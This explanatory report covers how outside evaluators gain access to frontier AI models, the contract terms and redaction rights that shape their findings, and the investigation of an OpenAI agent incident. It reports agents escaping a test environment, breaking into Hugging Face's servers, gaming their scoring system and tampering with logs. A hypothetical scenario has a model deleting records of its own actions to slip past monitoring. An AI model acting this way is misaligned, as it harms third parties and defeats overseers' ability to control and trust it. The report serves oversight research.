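*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into what it can do with the model, what the developer tells it about the model, and how much time it has.

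Some evaluators can't use a model until its release. With "black-box" access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. With "white-box" access, evaluators can study all of the internals and fine-tune the model.

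A developer can give evaluators details of its training data, its safeguards and the results of its own tests. It can allow them less than a week for testing before release, or more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels of access:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
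|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Despite the similar name, these are different from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues.

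An evaluation may not fit into one level of access. For its June 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR used the models through an interface and had no stated access to their internals, so this was a generous form of black-box access. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An evaluator can use such sources to learn how a company handles risk, which it can't learn by prompting a model.

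### How thin access produces false negatives

A false negative occurs when a model has a dangerous capability and the evaluator doesn't detect it. Sometimes this is just bad luck. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of attempts, and the evaluator makes n independent attempts, the chance of never seeing it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that a model without safeguards gives real help with a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and that the safeguards block nine out of ten of those answers. With these invented figures, the evaluator's chances of missing the danger are:

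| Version tested | Rate of dangerous answers | Chance of missing it in 100 attempts | Chance of missing it in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| With safeguards | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |

An evaluator given only the version with safeguards and time for 100 attempts would probably report that it found nothing. That would be true, but someone who later got around the safeguards would have a much more dangerous model than the report suggested. The evaluator could compensate with more attempts, unless the developer also capped its use of the model or gave it only a few days.

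More attempts don't help the evaluator find the behaviour if it never occurs under the test conditions, because p is then zero in the test. A model might misbehave only during training, for instance, or only when many copies of it work together for days.

Each kind of access addresses a different source of error. The chain of thought can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused or held back. Log-probabilities can make estimates less noisy, because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a rare answer to appear. Information about the developer's own tests can reveal gaps in them. Extra time lets the evaluator find out whether the model failed a task or the testing software was broken.

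Better access can also prevent false positives, in which an evaluator overestimates a danger, so developers have a selfish reason to provide it. Charnock and colleagues based their access levels on existing literature and discussions with experts, and didn't measure how many dangers evaluators catch at each level. Evaluators plausibly catch more at AL3 than at AL1, but the taxonomy doesn't show how many more.

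### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An evaluator with access only to models about to be released would not have tested it.

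OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI originally planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). They used the extra visits to review more data and run more experiments.

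Six days was very little time for the amount of material. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. To read them all in that time, three people reading eight hours a day would have had to get through about eight a minute.

The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in the report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. A longer investigation would still have needed AI help, but the team would have had more time to check the results.

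OpenAI also set the period under investigation. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that OpenAI defined the scope as 7 to 13 July. The version of Wijk and colleagues' report on Redwood's website lists 26 June to 13 July, so the limit may have been looser in practice, but the team focused mostly on the shorter period. The report also mentions earlier incidents from training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A study of one week can explain how the agents carried out the attack, but it is less useful for judging whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

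The investigators still learned a lot. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents discovered a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI said the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, and the two return visits suggest that it wanted the team to get better answers. But the team depended on OpenAI's goodwill for those visits, and might not have been invited back if the first two days had gone badly for the company.

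The team also could not say how typical the incident was. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. An evaluator could help settle such questions if it could choose which incidents to examine from the company's full list.

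### What the companies promised and what evaluators got

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the advance of their models, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

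Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

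OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. thezvi quotes many of the terms, which differ between the evaluators:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | No dates reported | Six weeks | No dates reported |
| Scope | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
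| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it | No interviews mentioned | Approved researchers | No terms reported |
| Internal messages | Access to internal tools, but no specific term reported for messages | No access to Slack | No access to Slack | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
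| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | No list reported, but the agreed access covers one run | Models and documents OpenAI has not selected | No list reported |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to the September promise, but Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the top one. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. It is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

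OpenAI's agreements don't match what Altman promised. An employee studying the same questions could presumably read the company's internal Slack messages and talk to a colleague without asking for approval. METR similarly wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This fairly describes part of the programme. Apollo will get unreleased models, checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour, which is far more than METR had in June for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the taxonomy used by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has greatly expanded access to models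 and information. The taxonomy has no separate category for access to people, which is where OpenAI has held back most.

### Who chooses the question

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, but within that run METR can set its own priorities, search the records and design experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

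A narrow scope can have advantages. Two people can examine one training run more thoroughly than they could examine a whole company, and OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which is a sensible place to look for new problems. But readers could easily take a good result from this run as evidence about all of OpenAI's models. An evaluator can reduce this risk by naming the run in its conclusion and listing the kinds of misbehaviour it didn't look for.

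Apollo will assess a broader set of questions: whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. These questions cover much of what an outsider would want to know about a model that might deceive its developer.

Goodfire's work is harder to describe as an independent assessment. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers. An evaluator that helps fix a training process would be partly judging its own work if it later assessed the result. The work may still make models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

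None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. Transluce may get closer in a second assessment of about eight weeks, which the parties intend to hold in early 2027. OpenAI plans to provide information on how test results affect its decisions to release models, so Transluce might notice if the company ignored its tests or explained away bad results.

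### Who may talk to whom

Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. Team members may see secrets worth billions of dollars, so some vetting is reasonable. But a developer could use this power to turn away the people most likely to find a problem. An evaluator that expected the developer to reject a known critic might not nominate one, and then there would be no refusal for anyone to see.

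Choosing the interviewees may matter even more. Suppose a monitoring system raised an alarm during training and nobody acted on it. The head of the monitoring team could accurately describe how the process should work, while an engineer on the night shift could explain that most alarms were false and staff had learned to ignore them. If OpenAI approved an interview only with the head of the team, the evaluator would hear accurate statements but still get the wrong impression. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots".

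OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements on things they learn informally. This would have helped in the example if the evaluator already knew about the engineer. It wouldn't help an engineer who wanted to approach the evaluator in confidence, because Apollo would have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR's October proposals included private interviews with staff, which would solve this problem.

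Access to Slack would help evaluators find out whom to ask. Messages from the day of an incident also show what people thought before they knew how it would end. Those people may remember their thinking differently in an interview months later.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Formal permission to talk is of little use to employees who are afraid to talk. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

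Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

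On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes their statement that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to speak freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

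OpenAI gave a very different account, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said little more about what the researchers had done, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

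Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on the blog thezvi, says that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people hadn't seen the company's evidence. OpenAI may have had a good reason it can't discuss. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even if that person works on safety and the recipient is a respected nonprofit.

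However, the effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. OpenAI employees know that METR's main contact lost his job, and that he says it was for talking to METR. They don't know what he did wrong, if anything, so they can't tell how to avoid it. The safest course for them is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear, without discussing the three cases, by giving staff written rules on what they may share with each evaluator and whom to ask when unsure.

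All three researchers also criticised the November agreements, arguing that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, he said nobody had a good answer. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but the limits on contacts and Slack are consistent with their argument.

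### Which limits are justified?

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Evaluators could unintentionally pass on what they know by asking a rival better questions. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider with access to a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

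These concerns justify keeping an evaluation team separate from the rest of its organisation. Anthropic already requires this of METR, whose embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The same concerns justify withholding a design that has no bearing on safety, but some designs do affect safety. For example, if a new architecture let a model reason in a form that people couldn't read, an evaluator would need to know about it to judge whether anyone could monitor the model. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. A better rule would let one or two named evaluators inspect the details on site, without taking copies, whenever they could explain why a finding depended on those details.

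Security is a good reason for strict controls on models without safeguards. A malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless evaluator could leak ways around the protections. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. Developers can also reasonably run background checks on evaluators. If a developer rejects a member of the evaluator's team, it should have to give the evaluator a specific reason, such as the person's job with a competitor, so that it can't use security as an excuse to exclude critics.

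Customer data and legal advice are also reasonable exclusions in most cases. Evaluators rarely need to know which customer typed a prompt, and the developer can remove names. Legal privilege needs a narrower definition, because a company could ask its lawyers to lead an incident investigation and then argue that the whole file was privileged. The evaluator can see the logs and the timeline of the incident while the lawyers' advice stays private.

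The case for limiting evaluators to approved contacts is weaker. Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can tell its staff which subjects to avoid. Supervising outsiders takes up employees' time, but Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the work. The liaison could arrange interviews without choosing who takes part or sitting in on them. A blanket ban on Slack is also hard to justify. OpenAI could exclude channels about personnel, customers and unrelated products, and still let evaluators read the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

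OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a short first project. Even generous access would be of limited use to a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "employee-level access means employee-level volume", and he expects METR's six people at Anthropic to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. A developer that starts with a narrow assessment could show that it is serious about going further by agreeing in advance on dates for wider access and a larger team.

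Evaluators can also make unjustified limits easier to spot. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, and Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. They could add a log of every model, record and interview they asked for, with the date and the developer's answer. One refusal might mean little, but readers would notice if a company had turned down every request about the same training run.

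## Can a sponsor change or block what the evaluator publishes?

Most of the agreements that have become public let the developer remove information from an evaluator's report, and some let it block the report's publication. The strictest contracts require the developer to approve the whole text. Others require its consent before the evaluator publishes anything confidential, or let it redact only the kinds of information both sides listed in advance. Under the loosest terms, the developer may only point out factual errors.

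Suppose an AI model deleted records of its own actions in 12 of 400 long test tasks, and the developer's monitoring system flagged only five of the 12. An engineer tells the evaluator that managers had known about such misses for two months. The evaluator concludes that the monitoring probably wouldn't catch deliberate sabotage. The table shows what the public would learn if the developer fully used its rights under these terms.

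| What the developer may do | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|
| Reject the whole text | Perhaps nothing, or one line in the system card saying that an outside team tested the model |
| Refuse consent for any non-public information | That the evaluator studied the monitoring, but possibly neither the figures nor the conclusion, since both rest on non-public tests |
| Redact only categories fixed in advance | The conclusion and probably the figures, but not how the model deleted the records |
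| Comment on factual accuracy only | Everything the evaluator chose to include, with any errors corrected |

By the evaluators' own accounts, developers have so far stopped well short of these limits.

### Approval of the whole text

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work for research, but they must get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing it. Evaluators also need advance permission to disclose confidential information, which includes anything they created or discovered by using an unreleased model. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential.

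OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both checks are reasonable, but a developer with a right of approval also decides what counts as accurate. The excerpt doesn't specify the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval. In the example, OpenAI could hold back the report until the evaluator agreed that "probably wouldn't catch deliberate sabotage" was too strong.

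In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI said that evaluators needed its approval for results from testing before release, but not for tests they ran independently on a released model. OpenAI also had the final say on what its system cards reported. Evaluators could avoid needing approval by waiting for the release, unless OpenAI never released the model or the test depended on reading the model's raw chain of thought.

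OpenAI lists METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 among the publications that went through its review. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist" about the model, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He said that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight. Readers cannot verify the effect of the redactions, but they can see from his list what kind of material is missing.

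The same system still applied in June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had an "informal understanding" that the review would cover confidentiality and intellectual property, not its conclusions about risk. It reported making no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it also said OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

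An informal understanding works as long as both sides want to keep working together. It would be most likely to fail if a finding threatened a major launch, and METR could not have enforced it in that case.

### Consent for non-public information

By June METR had obtained more freedom for a different project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies, and none of them had the right to approve it.

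The companies received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR didn't need their approval for the wording, including the report's conclusion that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust.

However, the companies could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. They could also leave the project without public notice at any point before approving the release of their information, so a reader of the report can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. If the developer in the example had left, the public would have learned nothing about its monitoring, and the industry might have looked safer as a result.

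OpenAI had similar rights over the report on the Hugging Face attack. It agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, for intellectual property reasons, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantitative detail and part of one agent's name. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text.

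These markings make the report easier to trust than one with unmarked cuts. They don't fully replace the missing text, because exact wording can matter for judging what an agent was trying to do, and readers can't check a paraphrase against the original.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. The first-page statement covers only removed information, not these edits. Some of them probably improved the report. But METR had reported no change of tone in its GPT-5.6 Sol report, even though OpenAI could have rejected the whole text. A looser contract evidently doesn't guarantee lighter editing, and a developer may care more about tone when a report covers an embarrassing incident than when it covers a routine test.

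A review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents gave the public less information. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Under these terms, the public might have learned that the monitoring in the example had weaknesses, but not how serious they were or whether anything was missing from the summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

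### The talks of October 2026

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October because they were concerned about trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, though Reuters had only one source for this.

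Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

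The agreements that followed fit these replies fairly well. The anonymous sources may still have been right, because the companies could have changed their position after 5 October. There was also at least one exception to the standard practice OpenAI described. Two weeks later, METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring review under terms that did not let them disclose redactions on their own.

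Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause can have the same effect as requiring the company's approval of the whole text if the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough. OpenAI's 2025 definition covered everything an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model, which would include every number in the example.

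### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's three tiers of access also determine what each evaluator may publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier don't, although Anthropic can still require redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has the same right to publish as those in the middle tier.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Infobae quotes, METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thought they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

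In the example, Anthropic might remove the steps by which the model deleted its records. METR could tell readers that it agreed, because the steps would help an attacker. If Anthropic also removed the five flagged cases, METR could say it saw no good reason to. Readers still wouldn't know how many cases were flagged, but they would have grounds to doubt any reassuring statement from Anthropic about its monitoring. Anthropic would therefore risk its credibility by redacting something just because it is embarrassing, provided METR is willing to complain in public.

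How well this protects METR's findings depends on how narrow the categories are. Anthropic gave information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. A category as wide as "training" could cover most of the evidence about why a model misbehaves. Publishing the list of categories would help readers judge how narrow they are, and need not reveal any secrets. The new terms also don't cover all of METR's work at Anthropic, since METR's October assessment came under the broader right to redact anything non-public.

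Clubic reports that Anthropic gives new evaluators less freedom at first so that it can see whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is sensible with SecureBio, because a careless publication about biological weapons could do real harm. But Anthropic will reconsider SecureBio's publication rights after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable during that review. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by setting a date for the decision and basing it on things unrelated to the findings, such as a security inspection.

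### Apollo's and Transluce's terms with OpenAI

Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms thezvi quotes. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and OpenAI's agreement to them an essential part of the pilot.

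The clause on unfavourable findings would stop OpenAI from openly censoring bad news. It would be hard to enforce in less obvious cases, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding is usually also confidential. In the example, OpenAI could remove "12 of 400" on the grounds that the figure came from an internal test, and Apollo couldn't prove that OpenAI had another motive.

Apollo could guard against a company withholding results as trade secrets by agreeing with it on the layout of the results tables before running any tests. A company willing to publish "0 of 400" would find it hard to justify withholding "12 of 400" from the same table.

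Under a separate restriction, Apollo can publish information based on its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. To report that managers in the example had known about the misses for two months, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm it or would have to find its own evidence, such as a dated alert. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers might then learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something about its monitoring, but not what it was.

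Asking for attestation makes sense because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour about another team. Readers also give an attested fact more weight than an anonymous remark, because the company can't later dismiss it as gossip.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out different terms. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

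However, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. If the model in the example were internal, OpenAI's board committee on safety and security would receive the full finding, but the public would not get even a redacted version. This is a serious gap, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype.

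### How a veto can return

A developer that has given up its veto can still weaken a finding by removing the evidence for it. Suppose the developer removes all the numbers from the report in the example but leaves the conclusion. It can then call the conclusion unsupported, and the evaluator can't respond without breaking its agreement. A cautious evaluator might anticipate this and tone down the conclusion to match the remaining evidence, in which case the developer would have changed the finding without editing it.

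Honest disagreements can lead to the same result. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a rival and also explain why the model deceives people.

Evaluators could make heavy redaction more visible by publishing a count of the redactions. A report might state that the company removed 14 passages, nine about training and five about security, and that three of the 14 contained the main evidence for a conclusion. Such a count would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark each one, because it didn't consider them important enough to mark.

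A count of redactions would still miss information that a company leaves out of its own documents. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

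Attestation can also work as a veto, especially when the evaluator has few other ways to check a claim. Apollo has no access to OpenAI's Slack, where it might have found messages about the two-month delay. If OpenAI refused to confirm the delay, Apollo might have no other evidence of it.

Asking for confirmation also puts the employee at risk. If only a handful of approved people knew about the delay, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it. After the dismissals in October, an engineer might prefer not to raise the subject. Apollo could reduce this risk by collecting questions from several conversations and asking OpenAI to confirm a list of dated facts without saying where they came from. It could also set a deadline of, say, 20 days, and publish a claim as unconfirmed if OpenAI had neither confirmed it nor given evidence against it by then.

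Evaluators sometimes soften their reports before the company asks for anything. METR and Redwood wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation they were aware that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data.

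METR described similar choices in the Frontier Risk Report. To preserve its relationships with the companies, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These omissions may have been harmless, since any careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim. They would be worrying if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered the company.

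METR and Redwood's caution is easy to defend in a single case. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and if it had regretted this, the public might have had only the company's own account of the next incident. But if evaluators are always this cautious, developers will learn that they can get a gentler report by inviting evaluators in. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

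METR and Redwood were unusually honest in admitting the pressure to soften their report, but readers can't tell from the admission how much milder it became. An evaluator could limit the effect by choosing a severity scale before seeing the evidence, or by having a colleague who never deals with the company write the summary. Developers could do more by promising to invite outside investigators after every incident above a certain severity. If OpenAI did this, the tone of one report would have less effect on whether it invited anyone to investigate the next incident.

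### What confidentiality protects

Evaluators shouldn't publish everything they learn. A precise account of how a model got past a monitor could help someone else do the same, and a model's raw reasoning might show a rival how its developer trains models. Technology companies ordinarily bar the firms they work with from sharing such information without consent. The evaluator METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. Without that check, developers would probably share less with evaluators, and a report with a few redactions can be more useful than an unredacted one based on public information.

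A contract also can't prevent every leak. In a policy published in February, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators are still a target for attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

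The companies therefore have reason to want further protection, but the two measures that Reuters said were under discussion in October both have drawbacks. Having company employees observe the evaluators might prevent leaks, but staff would speak less openly in front of an observer. The other measure would bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would do less damage if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have compared four companies in one report, and few other evaluators could take its place.

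These arguments justify hiding details much more often than conclusions. A competitor can't build a better model from the sentence "the monitoring probably wouldn't catch deliberate sabotage". An attacker might find it useful, which is a reason to let the developer fix the problem before the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols, and in computer security these usually give a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders describe it. The sentence might also embarrass a company about to sell shares to the public, but that doesn't make it a trade secret, and investors would have a legitimate interest in knowing it.

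Many commercial secrets also lose their value with age. One of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Evaluators could ask for a similar time limit on each redaction, after which they could publish the passage unless the company gave a new reason to withhold it. Details of how a company trained a model in 2026 may be of little use to its rivals by 2028, but readers could still use them to check the evaluator's conclusions.

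## What happens when an evaluator and a developer disagree?

METR and the developers it reviews usually settle questions of fact within weeks. Disagreements about whether a test was good enough last longer, and some have recurred across reports. The evidence comes from six reviews that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. Five covered Anthropic's risk reports, and one covered OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. In all five Anthropic reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but criticised part of the company's argument.

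It helps to separate four kinds of disagreement, because each needs a different remedy:

- **Fact:** The two sides disagree about what happened or what a figure is. Someone can check the records.
- **Method:** They disagree about whether a test or survey could have detected the danger. Settling this may take a better test.
- **Inference:** They accept the same evidence but draw different conclusions from it.
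- **Acceptable risk:** They agree on how large a risk is but not on whether to take it. More evidence won't settle this, so someone with authority has to decide.

METR instead classifies its objections by severity and by whether they concern the information provided or the reasoning. A "significant" issue adds real uncertainty to a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion, while a "critical" issue is serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion.

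### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* traces this argument back to a small survey:

1. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own had stopped being useful, because models now scored too high on them.
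2. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.
3. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold, and concluded that it could not automate AI research.
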